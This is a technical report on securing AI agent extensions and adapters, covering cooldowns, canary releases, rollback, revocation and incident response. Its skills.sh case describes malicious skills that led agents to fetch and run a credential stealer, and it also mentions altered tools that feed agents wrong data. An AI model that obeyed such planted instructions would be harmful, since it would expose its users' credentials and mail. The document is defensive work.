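A central gate is also more reliable than a setting on each machine. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, describes a proxy that holds back npm and PyPI releases for seven days. In its first twelve days it refused 71 downloads, and the ones he checked were normal releases of common web development tools. These refusals suggest how inconvenient the delay is, but they don't measure how much protection it gives. The company's internal catalogue could apply the same rule to skills and bundles, which package managers' settings don't cover.

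The cooldown also has to cover any libraries that aren't bundled with the adapter. Otherwise, a ten-day-old version of the adapter could bring in a release of examplefold that came out an hour ago. Applying the cooldown to dependencies at every depth, as pnpm does, prevents this.

Users seem to tolerate the delay. By the end of April 2026, 135 of the 1,462 popular GitHub repositories that Tanaka and colleagues studied had adopted Dependabot's cooldown, and none had dropped it entirely. But adoption grew fastest in March and April, so many of these projects had had little time to drop it. Of the general waiting periods, 64.3% were seven days.

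### Delays in extension stores

Since version 1.123, released on 3 June 2026, the code editor VS Code has waited two hours before automatically installing a new version of an extension, as InfoQ's *VS Code 1.123 Adds Two-Hour Extension Update Delay* (2026) reports. The delay doesn't apply when a user clicks the update button, when an extension is newly installed, or when it comes from Microsoft, GitHub or OpenAI. Administrators can set a longer delay for the whole company.

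Two hours is probably too short, because at least half of the 41 malicious releases were online for longer, although most of them were npm packages, not editor extensions. Cursor, an editor built around AI agents, gives team administrators more control. According to a reply to jsimecek in *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*, they can hold back first installations as well as updates for a minimum number of hours.

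These delays are cooldowns, since all users with the same setting become eligible for a new version the same length of time after its release. Debian, a Linux distribution, comes closer to a staged release. A maintainer's upload goes first to people who have chosen to get new versions early by running the "unstable" edition. It moves to "testing" after two to ten days, depending on its urgency and on whether the package has tests. The "stable" edition gets updates through a separate process.

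### Urgent security fixes

Waiting also leaves known flaws in place for longer. *YUL* (2026), a paper on supply-chain security for coding agents, makes this objection to cooldowns. If version 2.4.1 fixes a serious flaw, delaying it by seven days on 2,000 agents adds 14,000 agent-days of exposure.

Most tools exempt security updates from the waiting period. Dependabot opens them immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). It also switches off any cooldown in pnpm or Yarn for those updates, because the package manager could otherwise block the fix. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait if the installed version has an advisory against it.

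Such exemptions work only after somebody has published an advisory. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined Maven, the main registry for Java, and found that some fixes come out before the flaw is public. Until then, a cooldown delays the fix like any other release. But the study found that most projects miss this early window anyway, because they adopt fixes through routine updates. Projects that used Dependabot's version updates, which propose each new release as it appears, had the shortest delays, but few projects used them. Well-run projects may be more likely to turn on version updates, so the setting may not explain the whole difference.

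For the adapter, a sensible rule is to skip the cooldown only when an independent advisory, not just the publisher's release notes, lists 2.4.1 as the fixed version. The release should still go through a canary, but a shorter one with more agents.

### If everybody waits

Cooldowns seem to depend on other people taking the risk of installing a new release first. If every customer waited seven days, a fault that appears only in use would surface in the second week instead of the first.

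This objection is weaker for malware than for ordinary bugs. Security companies scan new packages without using them for real work, as Koi did with postmark-mcp, and many customers update early because they have an urgent reason or no cooldown. But scanners won't discover that version 2.4.1 loses attachments in one company's mail system. And if few people scan small adapters, seven days without a reported problem are weak evidence that one is safe. The company needs its own test in both cases.

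### A canary release for adapter 2.4.1

*ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual canary method in cloud services. A controller sends a fraction of the traffic to the new version for a set time, watches some measurements, and then either gives everyone the new version or goes back to the old one. With agents, it is better to split the agents between versions than to split their calls, because an adapter may keep information between calls, and an agent that switched versions in the middle of a task would produce confusing results.

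1. Choose the canary group. Take 20 agents at random from each important kind of user, in proportion to its size. They should cover the company's departments, language models, operating systems and mailbox sizes. Twenty agents from the IT department would say little about how the adapter handles the sales team's mail.
2. Choose a control group in the same way and keep it on 2.4.0. Comparing the canary with last week's figures would also pick up changes in workload or at the mail provider.
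3. Keep everything else the same. Both groups need the same models, system prompts and other extensions until the test ends.
4. Measure the normal variation. Compare two groups that both run 2.4.0 for a day or two, to see how far apart they drift without any change.
5. Write down the measurements, the stop rules and the length of the test before anyone installs 2.4.1.
6. Give the canary group its own lockfile with the digest of 2.4.1, and make sure that automatic updates are off for everyone else.
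7. Stop if a rule fires. Otherwise, widen the release to 200 agents and then to all 2,000, and keep the measurements running.

People who have waited for a new feature tend to find reasons to ignore a bad result, so the stop rules should work without a meeting. For the adapter, they could look like this:

| Measurement | Where to record it | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | The host | The digest differs from the approved one |
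| Destinations | The sandbox or broker | The adapter tries to contact a host that isn't on its list |
| Recipients | The gateway to the mail provider | A message has an address that wasn't in the agent's call |
| Data volume | The gateway | The average message is 20% larger than in the control group |
| Errors | The host | The rate is significantly higher than in the control group |
| Task success | A fixed set of test tasks | The canary group completes 5% fewer tasks |

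A single event is enough to trigger any of the first three rules, because a good release should never cause one. The percentages are examples, and the company should base its own on the variation it found in step 4.

The extension shouldn't supply any of these measurements, because a malicious one can report whatever its author likes. With postmark-mcp 1.0.16, errors, destinations and tool definitions would have looked normal, and the hidden copy would have added almost nothing to the size of a request. Only the check on recipients would have caught it, on the first message.

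Task success is a particularly weak sign of harm. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, gave an agent 16 tasks and replaced some tools with altered ones that had the same descriptions. Wrong data from these tools affected 15 of the tasks. Checking the tools' identity reduced that to nine, but the agent's success score stayed the same. The company should measure task success to learn whether 2.4.1 is useful, and rely on the other measurements for security.

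### How many calls the canary needs

Let p be the chance that one call to a bad release produces a sign that the company can detect. If the calls are independent, the chance of at least one sign in n calls is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 1,000, the formula reaches 95% at 2,995 calls. If each agent makes 50 calls a day to the adapter (20 messages plus searches and reads), 20 agents make 1,000 calls a day and the canary takes three days.

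| Calls with a sign | Calls for a 95% chance of detection | Time with 20 agents | Time with 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 1 | Minutes | Minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.3 days | 0.03 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 days | 0.3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 days | 3 days |

Improving the measurement can save more time than adding installations to the group. A release like postmark-mcp 1.0.16 belongs in the first row if email recipients are checked, but it might never show a sign of trouble if they aren't.

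A clean canary only puts a likely upper limit on p. If n calls produce no sign, the company can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms, which gives np ≈ 3 when p is small. After 3,000 clean calls, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 is still possible. The 2,000 agents make 100,000 calls a day in total, so a full release at that rate could produce nearly 100 bad calls a day. The company should therefore widen the release in steps and keep measuring.

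Errors need a different calculation because 2.4.0 produces some as well. Suppose its error rate is 2%, and the company wants to notice a rise to 3%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of calls needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.03. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. The result is about 3,800 calls per group, or just under four days with 20 agents in each. A rise to 4% would take only about 1,140 calls per group, but a rise to 2.5% would take about 13,800.

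The control group can be much larger than the canary group, since most agents stay on 2.4.0. With 200 control agents, the company can detect the rise to 3% after only about 2,400 calls from the canary group. That is a day and a half sooner, without exposing any more agents to the new version.

Staff also shouldn't test the error rates every day and stop at the first significant difference. Testing the accumulating data five times at even intervals, each time at the 5% level, raises the risk of a false alarm to about 14%. They should compare the rates once, at the planned end, or use a statistical method designed for repeated testing. The three rules that need only one event can run continuously because they don't depend on this comparison.

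For an ordinary update, the company might take 12 days: a seven-day cooldown, four days with 20 agents and one day with 200. For an urgent fix, it could skip the cooldown and start with 200 agents, which make 3,000 calls in about eight hours.

### A stable identity during the canary

Canary releases cause trouble for organisations that certify an agent or tie its audit records to a cryptographic identity. Common controllers such as Argo Rollouts and Spinnaker identify software by its digest, so two identities run side by side during the test, and a certificate for one doesn't cover the other. Qin and colleagues built ICAN-Deploy to solve this for robots controlled by a language model.

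They separate the names of an agent's capabilities from the versions. The identity is a SHA-256 digest of the agent's main instructions, two policy files, the sorted list of capability names, an operator-assigned profile and the version of the runtime software. The capabilities' own version numbers are in a separate table outside the digest. An update of the capability "grasp" from 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 then works as follows:

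1. A validator checks that the new version is compatible with the agent.
2. The system tries the new version in a shadow run, before it takes over any real work.
3. The system enters 1.1.0 in a provisional table, and the canary begins.
4. If the measurements are good enough, the system moves 1.1.0 to the table of active versions and clears the provisional entry in a single step.
5. If they aren't, or if the controller crashes, the system clears the provisional entry and 1.0.0 remains active.

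Adding or removing a capability name does change the identity, so an operator has to do that separately.

The researchers ran 100 canary cycles on a simulated robot arm, and the identity stayed the same at all 400 recorded transitions. When they included the versions in the digest, every cycle produced three different identities. They also made the controller's source of measurements crash in 50 runs, and the old version remained active each time. Without the crash-handling code, the provisional version stayed active after the canary ended in all 50 runs. Entering the canary took an average of 1.7 milliseconds, excluding the 30-second observation period.

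The crash test is the most useful result for other companies, because a canary controller that fails halfway can leave an untested version running. The stable identity is less surprising, since the researchers had left versions out of the digest, and they acknowledge the risk of circularity. They didn't test how well a canary detects bad releases. They also say they would need 334 cycles to detect a delay of 2 milliseconds, but their own formula gives about four. This mistake doesn't affect the results on identity.

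Qin and colleagues point out that a stable identity doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. Version 1.42.0 of "grasp" could use far more force than 1.0.0 under the same identity. An email adapter that began copying messages to a stranger would also keep its identity. The company could attach its audit records to a stable name such as "email-adapter", but it should log the exact digest with every call and keep approving digests rather than names in the lockfile.

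### Faults that a canary misses

A three-day canary won't catch code that waits 30 days before it acts. Aun and colleagues' short trial runs missed many malicious updates for this reason. A longer canary helps only if it outlasts the delay, which the attacker chooses. It is better to keep the checks on recipients and destinations running permanently.

An attacker may also target particular people. Suppose the harmful code runs in only one mailbox in 100, such as those of the finance staff. With 20 randomly chosen agents, the chance of including at least one such mailbox is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, however many calls each agent makes. The company would need 299 agents to raise that chance to 95%. Choosing some agents from each department helps if the attacker targets certain departments, but not if the code looks for one person's name.

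The formulas above assume independent calls, but calls from the same agent tend to resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of calls by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of calls per agent and ρ measures how similar they are, from 0 for unrelated calls to 1 for identical ones. With 20 agents making 150 calls each and ρ at only 0.01, the divisor is 2.49, so 3,000 calls are worth about 1,200 independent ones. If 200 agents make 15 calls each, the divisor is 1.14 and the same total is worth about 2,600. More agents for a shorter time therefore give better evidence than a few agents for a long time, but they put more mailboxes at risk.

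Language models add variation. A model may answer the same request with two calls one time and five the next, and its provider may update it during the test. If both groups use the same model, an update affects both, though the extra noise can still hide a small difference. The company can remove the model from part of the comparison by recording a set of calls and sending it to both 2.4.0 and 2.4.1. The replay should use a test mailbox, because otherwise real recipients would get every message twice. A replay won't show how the model reacts to a changed description, so the live canary is still necessary.

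### Servers that change without a new package

When a remote server's operator changes its code, the company receives no new package, so it can't delay the update or keep a control group on the old version. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls it a "rug pull" when a server gains trust and then becomes harmful, and notes that current hosts don't alert users when tool definitions change.

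Changes are common, though most are probably harmless. *Same Name, Different Server* examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of these, 8,900 had more than one version. Among those 8,900, 40.6% had changed what they advertised without changing any identifier, for example by rewriting a description. In 4.2%, or about 370 servers, the registry entry kept its name but pointed to a different host. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so customers can't use it to check whether those have changed.

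Remote servers also stop working. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed a group of them for twelve weeks, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. A rise in errors from a remote adapter is therefore more likely to come from a fault than an attack, but the company needs to know about either.

Even a fixed version number doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Chen, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses under the same version number, three of them after a reinstallation.

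Their method could be used to check a remote adapter continuously. When the company approves the server, it sends a set of test calls and stores the replies. Later it repeats a random selection of those calls without telling the server which ones are tests. It removes details that always change, such as times and request numbers, and compares the new replies with the stored ones. In the researchers' tests, 64 random calls were enough to reject every altered tool whose replies to the test calls differed from the original's. Two altered tools always passed because none of the stored calls triggered the difference.

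The method also can't detect theft that leaves the replies unchanged, such as a remote server copying mail, so the company still has to limit the data it sends. It can also ask the operator for a separate address for each version, which would make an ordinary canary release possible. But the company can't verify that the operator runs a different version at each address.

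## Rolling back and revoking a bad release

Suppose 200 agents are running adapter 2.4.1 when a stop rule fires or a security firm reports that the release is malicious. A rollback reinstalls the earlier version, 2.4.0, on the machines. A revocation declares a key, certificate, release or credential no longer valid, so that other systems stop accepting it. A malicious release usually requires both, because a rollback doesn't invalidate a password that the attacker has already copied.

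### The incident procedure

1. Stop new installs. Remove 2.4.1 from the lockfile, block its digest in the internal catalogue and pause the adapter's updates. Tell all staff which release is bad, and ask them not to cancel tokens, end processes or uninstall anything on their own.
2. Disable the running adapter. Set the broker to refuse every request from 2.4.1. If the adapter holds its own key, disable it in the host instead.
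3. Isolate affected machines. Cut them off from the network but leave them switched on, and copy their memory and disks before changing anything.
4. Find every copy. Look up the digest of 2.4.1 in the inventory, including past installations. Then search the machines for the digests of its individual files, because somebody may have copied them into another folder or extension.
5. Restore 2.4.0 by digest. Take it from the company's own store, compare it with the approved digest and install it without enabling it. If malicious code ran on a machine, rebuild the machine first.
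6. Replace exposed credentials. Cancel everything that 2.4.1 could have read, not only the mail key. Issue new credentials to clean machines, then enable 2.4.0.
7. Check what the release sent. Compare the mail provider's log with the agents' own calls, and search the network logs for unknown destinations. Look for any use of the stolen credentials between the first installation and the moment of cancellation.
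8. Record it. Write down what happened, when, and who decided each step.

An ordinary fault, such as lost attachments, doesn't need steps 3, 6 and 7. If staff can't yet tell a fault from an attack, they should assume an attack.

Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes how the software company responded in May 2026, when malware from the TanStack packages was spreading. Before touching any credential, Infinum told its whole engineering team to leave tokens and processes alone until it had checked their machines. It then used its device management software to search every machine at once for files left by the malware, and found none. Infinum advises against asking engineers to check their own machines, because some will miss the message and one wrong reaction can set off the malware. A search for known traces can miss a new variant, so a company should also check its inventory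 for anyone who installed the release.

### Isolate first, then revoke

The malware that Infinum was looking for made it dangerous to revoke a stolen token immediately, which is the usual first response. It installed a background program that checked every 60 seconds, for 24 hours, whether GitHub still accepted the token, and deleted the user's home directory if it didn't. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45321*, an entry on the TanStack compromise, therefore tells users to isolate affected systems before they revoke tokens.

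A worm that spread through the caching libraries keyv and cacheable in August set a similar trap. Marinho (2026) explains in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* that this program reacted only to an error message from GitHub. It then ran a command that the attacker supplied and could change remotely, so nobody could predict what cancelling the token would do. Disconnecting the machine was safe because the error message could not arrive, and it also stopped the theft of data. The program deleted itself after about 24 hours, so staff had to copy the evidence before then.

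Isolation isn't safe against every variant. GitLab (2025) analysed an earlier worm that destroyed the user's files when it lost access to both GitHub and npm. The code GitLab published doesn't clearly distinguish a cancelled token from a dead network connection, so disconnecting a machine might have triggered the deletion. Staff can pause a virtual machine and save its state before disconnecting it, since a paused program can't run the deletion. They can't do this with an ordinary laptop, but isolating it is still the better choice if the company has backups, because the company can restore deleted files but can't take back stolen ones.

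Waiting also exposes more mail. At 20 messages per agent per day, the 200 mailboxes handle about 167 messages an hour, and the attacker can read them all until somebody cancels the credentials. Marinho recommends removing the malware before replacing any credential. If an attacker is already using the stolen credentials, the company could reasonably cancel them sooner, from a clean machine, once every affected machine is offline. It must then keep those machines offline until it has cleaned or rebuilt them. An infected machine could still be undiscovered, which is a good reason to finish searching for copies before cancelling the credentials.

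Marinho revokes npm tokens first because the worm used them to spread, then GitHub, cloud and other credentials. He warns that issuing a new token isn't enough if the old one still works.

### When an old version is an attack

An attacker may also want the company to go back to 2.4.0. If 2.4.1 fixes a security flaw, someone who controls the network connection or a copy of the registry could offer 2.4.0 as the latest release. Its signature is genuine, so it would pass an ordinary signature check. *RFC 9124*, a document on updating connected devices by the internet standards body IETF, lists this threat first. The host needs a way to tell a rollback the company chose from an attacker's replay of an old file.

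The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for secure software updates that dates from 2009, provides one. A TUF repository publishes signed metadata files alongside the packages. Each metadata file has its own version number and expiry date, and four roles sign them:

| Role | What its file contains |
|---|---|
| Root | The keys that hosts should trust for all the roles |
| Targets | The approved files, with their digests and sizes |
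| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file |
| Timestamp | The digest and version number of the current snapshot |

When a host looks for updates, it first updates its root file, then fetches the timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order. It rejects any file that lacks enough valid signatures, has expired or has a lower version number than one it has already accepted. It downloads the package and compares the digest only after these checks pass.

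Suppose version 56 of the company's targets file approved adapter 2.4.0, and version 57 replaced it with 2.4.1. To go back, the company signs version 58, which names 2.4.0 again. A host that has seen version 57 accepts version 58 and installs the old package. If an attacker sends version 56 to the host, the host rejects it, even though it names the same package. Only the metadata's version number has to rise, so the company can return to an old release by signing new metadata.

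Expiry dates limit how long an attacker can hide version 58 by continuing to send version 57, which TUF calls a freeze attack. The Update Framework's *Security* page states that trust should expire if nobody renews it. If each timestamp file lasts one day, the attacker can hide the rollback for at most a day before the host reports a problem. TUF leaves the response to the software that uses it. For the email adapter, the host could stop loading extensions until it gets a fresh timestamp, but then a failure of the catalogue would also stop everyone's mail. With a shorter expiry, the host would detect an attack sooner, but a catalogue failure would be more likely to stop mail.

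An attacker who steals signing keys can publish metadata with an enormous version number, so that hosts treat every later file as old. TUF's term for this is a fast-forward attack. To recover, the root key holders replace the timestamp and snapshot keys, and hosts then delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files so that they accept lower version numbers again.

These protections depend on correct software. Cybersecurity Help describes a flaw in the Go implementation of TUF, which checked version numbers incorrectly and so let attackers force older versions on users. Vulners' *CVE-2025-2888* describes a fault in tough, another TUF client, which stored the wrong timestamp data during a snapshot rollback and then rejected the next update until someone cleared its cache. The company can test for both problems by sending an old catalogue to a test host, which should reject it and then accept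 the current one.

### Two safe ways back to 2.4.0

The first is the new signed metadata described above. The package keeps its digest, so the earlier approval still applies, and the company doesn't need the publisher's help. But this only works if the installer follows the catalogue. Many installers select the highest version number, so they would ignore 2.4.0 or reinstall 2.4.1 at the next update.

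For those installers, the publisher can release the old code again under a higher version number, 2.4.2. Browser extension stores use this method. According to Google's *Rollback a published Chrome Web Store item*, the developer enters a new version number, and the old code goes live in the store within a minute, without a new review. Browsers then install it at their next update. Mozilla's *Roll back to a previous version of your add-on* describes the same method for Firefox, where the update reaches users within 24 hours by default.

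Republishing changes the digest, because the version number is part of the package. The company should confirm that only the version number differs from 2.4.0 before approving 2.4.2. If the publisher is unavailable or is the attacker, the company can build 2.4.2 itself, but it has to sign the package with its own key and set its hosts to expect that signer.

The new version number can also mislead people. If a vulnerability database lists a flaw as fixed in 2.4.1, a scanner will report 2.4.2 as safe, although it contains the old code. The lockfile entry should therefore state that 2.4.2 is a re-release of 2.4.0. In Chrome, a second rollback returns to the version that was live before the first one, so a developer who rolls back twice in a hurry restores the bad release.

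If 2.4.1 contained both a backdoor and a security fix, neither method gives a safe adapter. The company has to leave the adapter off until a clean fix appears, or restore 2.4.0 and block the vulnerable function.

### What each kind of revocation reaches

| What somebody revokes | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A signing key | New installations signed with that key, on hosts that have received the change | Installed copies, unless the host checks signatures at every load |
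| A certificate | The same, on hosts that check for revoked certificates | Packages signed before the revocation date, if the host still accepts them |
| A release | Installing or loading that exact digest, on hosts that use the block list | The same code with one byte changed |
| A registry listing | New downloads from that registry | Installed copies, copies in other registries, and the same extension under a new name |
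| An access token | Use of the account through that token | The adapter's code, other credentials and anything the attacker has already copied |

Revoking a key can also break good releases. If a thief signed 2.4.1 with the publisher's stolen key, the publisher probably signed 2.4.0 with the same key, so 2.4.0 will also fail signature verification. The company can still restore 2.4.0 if it approved that release's digest before the theft and its installer accepts the approval without a valid signature.

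TUF lets a repository replace its keys while existing clients can still verify updates. The root role signs a new root file with enough old keys to meet the old file's threshold and enough new keys to meet the new file's. In the specification's example, the old file requires two signatures and the new one three, so the new file needs at least two from the old keys and three from the new. A host that has been offline for a year checks every intermediate root file in order. To stop trusting one publisher, the catalogue's owner signs new metadata that omits that publisher's key. TUF offers no safe recovery if an attacker has stolen enough root keys to sign a new root file.

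Removing a listing is the weakest of these measures. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) reports that a malicious skill came back as "clawdhub1" and was still active when Snyk published its warning.

### The skills.sh campaign

In July 2026, an attacker used the skills.sh registry to spread skills that imitated those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the main events:

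- 2 July: The attacker copied Paperclip's source code into a GitHub organisation with a similar name.
- 5 July: The copied skills began to collect installs on skills.sh. They were still identical to the originals.
- 11 July: The attacker added the same malicious installation guide in seven places. That day the leading skill was eighth on the registry's list of trending skills.
- 30 July: The attacker added a script that ran the malware automatically when somebody installed the Paperclip copy.
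- 1 August: Zenity noticed the skills, which were still trending.
- 2 August: Vercel, which owns the registry, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

The main skill files looked harmless. They contained an instruction to open the installation guide only when the agent needed to install or start Paperclip, and the guide contained an instruction to download and run a program from the attacker's server. On a Mac or Linux machine, the program checked 127 locations for keys, passwords and settings, and sent what it found to the attacker.

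The figure of 1.7 million downloads is the sum of the install counters for all these skills. The number of victims is unknown and probably much smaller, because one user can install several skills, or the same skill several times, and many agents may never have opened the guide. Some installs also date from before 11 July.

Twelve hours is a fast response, but the skills had been malicious for three weeks before anyone reported them. When the same attacker uploaded two packages with a similar password stealer to PyPI, researchers found one in under two hours and the other within an hour, probably because many more companies scan PyPI.

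Removing the skills from the registry did not remove them from users' machines, and TechRadar reports that users have to delete installed skills themselves. Zenity warns that the instructions may remain on those machines and in other repositories that copied them. An agent with an old copy could keep downloading the malware as long as the attacker's server responded.

Zenity advises companies to search their network logs for contact with that server. If the malware ran, they should treat the agent and its machine as compromised. If they can't rule that out, they should replace every credential the agent could reach. Searching only for altered SKILL.md files could miss a copy, because the command was in a separate document. But all seven copies of the guide that appeared on 11 July were identical, so searching for one digest would find them all.

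### Turning off copies that people have installed

A registry that only offers downloads has no connection to copies already downloaded. A host can do more about a bad release because it loads the extension each time. The table compares skills.sh with several hosts and their stores, based on documentation from Google, Mozilla, Anthropic and Microsoft (*Extension runtime security* and *Control which extensions cannot be installed*).

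| Registry or host | What happens to installed copies | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| skills.sh | Nothing, until the user deletes them | Each user |
| Firefox | Disabling a version stops only new installs. A rollback replaces installed copies at the next update | The extension's developer |
| Chrome | A rollback replaces them at the next update | The extension's developer |
| VS Code | The editor uninstalls any extension on Microsoft's block list | Microsoft |
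| Edge | The browser disables blocked extensions, and users can't turn them back on | The company's administrator |
| Claude Desktop | Turning on the allowlist deletes all existing desktop extensions | The company's administrator |

A rollback by the developer is useless if the developer is the attacker, so the company needs a control that works without them. VS Code's block list provides one for extensions that Microsoft has confirmed as malicious. By 11 June 2025, Microsoft had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code that year and removed 110 (Microsoft, 2025). A company that finds a malicious extension before Microsoft confirms it can't wait for that review and has to use its own controls.

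Edge's block list is precise, but Edge automatically turns an extension back on when an administrator takes it off the list, so staff who tidy up the list after an incident could reactivate the bad release. Claude Desktop's allowlist is less precise in an emergency because turning it on deletes good extensions too. Anthropic also gives administrators settings that turn off all desktop extensions or all local Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. Claude Desktop can block a single tool on an MCP server that an administrator installs centrally. This stops the model from calling the tool, but the server's other code may still run, so it isn't enough against malware.

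The more often hosts check for a block, the sooner they stop a bad release. If all 2,000 agents ran the bad release and their hosts checked once a day at random times, the average delay would be 12 hours, and the agents would handle 20,000 messages before the block reached them. With a check every five minutes, they would handle about 70.

Automatic removal can delete evidence that staff need, so the company should first disable a malicious extension, then copy the disk, and only then delete the extension. Automatic removal also lets whoever controls the block list switch off everyone's tools, so changes to the list need a second person's approval, as changes to the lockfile do.

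### What a rollback can't undo

- Sent emails. The adapter can't recall the copies that 2.4.1 sent to an attacker. The company can only work out which messages left and warn the people they concern.
- Stolen data. Replacing a credential stops further access, but the attacker keeps every file already copied.
- Changed databases. Version 2.4.0 will work with whatever records 2.4.1 altered. Restoring a backup also loses the legitimate changes made since, whereas reversing the bad changes one by one requires a complete log. Google also warns that a rollback can cause data loss or break an extension if the newer version changed the format of stored data.
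- Agent memory. Staff should compare each agent's memory files with a copy from before the update and remove anything they can't explain.
- Malware elsewhere on the machine. Unit 42 found malicious skills that created scheduled jobs, which kept the attacker's connection open after users had removed the skill.

The worms of 2026 also left commands in people's projects. According to VentureBeat, the May worm's commands for Claude Code and VS Code were in the project folder, so uninstalling the infected package did not remove them. In the August attack, according to Marinho, similar commands were in the source repository, and opening a downloaded copy could start the malware. An engineer investigating the attack, or an AI agent asked to look at the code, could start it this way. Investigators should therefore open suspect folders only on an isolated machine.

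Marinho recommends rebuilding any machine on which the malware definitely ran, because a list of known traces may be incomplete. Rebuilding an ordinary laptop can take a day's work. Agents that run in containers require much less work, because the company can replace the containers from a clean image.

### Records, drills and marketplace duties

The procedure depends on records from before the incident. Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, lists four questions that they should answer: what ran, what access it had at the time, what it changed, and when it stopped. For the email adapter, the company needs:

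- a log of every call, with the time, the agent, the adapter's digest and the recipients
- the history of installations and removals on each machine
- the permissions and credentials that each release had, and the dates of any changes
- a stored copy of the last good release, with its evidence and settings

The logs have to be on a separate system that the adapter can't write to. Otherwise malware could delete them, as the August worm deleted its own files.

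Bouzoukas wants marketplaces to keep such records too. He proposes six minimum duties:

1. Verify the publisher's signature and track versions, so that an upload under a new name doesn't hide the source.
2. State in plain language what each extension can access and do, and give it only the permissions it needs.
3. Restrict risky actions by default.
4. Give users a readable history of what ran, what access it used and what changed.
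5. Provide a kill switch that actually stops an extension from running.
6. Remove abusive extensions within a stated time and notify the affected users.

He also asks marketplaces to publish the share of extensions with a verified publisher and clear access statements, and the typical time needed to disable an extension and to remove one that proves malicious. These proposals are not law, but he suggests that consumer protection agencies could enforce some of them and that governments could require them when buying AI agents.

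The skills.sh case supports the distinction between removing an extension and stopping it. The registry would have scored well on removal time, but installed copies could still run. Such a registry would find it hard to meet the duties alone, because once an agent has copied a skill into a folder, only the agent's host can disable the skill or record what it did. Sending those records to the marketplace would reveal a lot about customers' work. It seems better for hosts to keep the records and check a block list that the marketplace publishes. Customers should ask for the longest disabling time as well as the typical one, because a single forgotten machine can go on leaking mail.

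A company can measure its own response times in a drill. Staff install a harmless test extension on a random selection of machines, including a laptop that is switched off, and then declare it malicious without warning the response team. They record how long it takes to stop new installs, cut off the last running copy, list every affected machine and get the previous version working with new credentials. At least one drill should simulate malware that reacts to a cancelled token, so that the team practises waiting before it cancels tokens. Infinum found no infected machines in May, but it concluded from the response that central scanning should be a planned part of its procedure.
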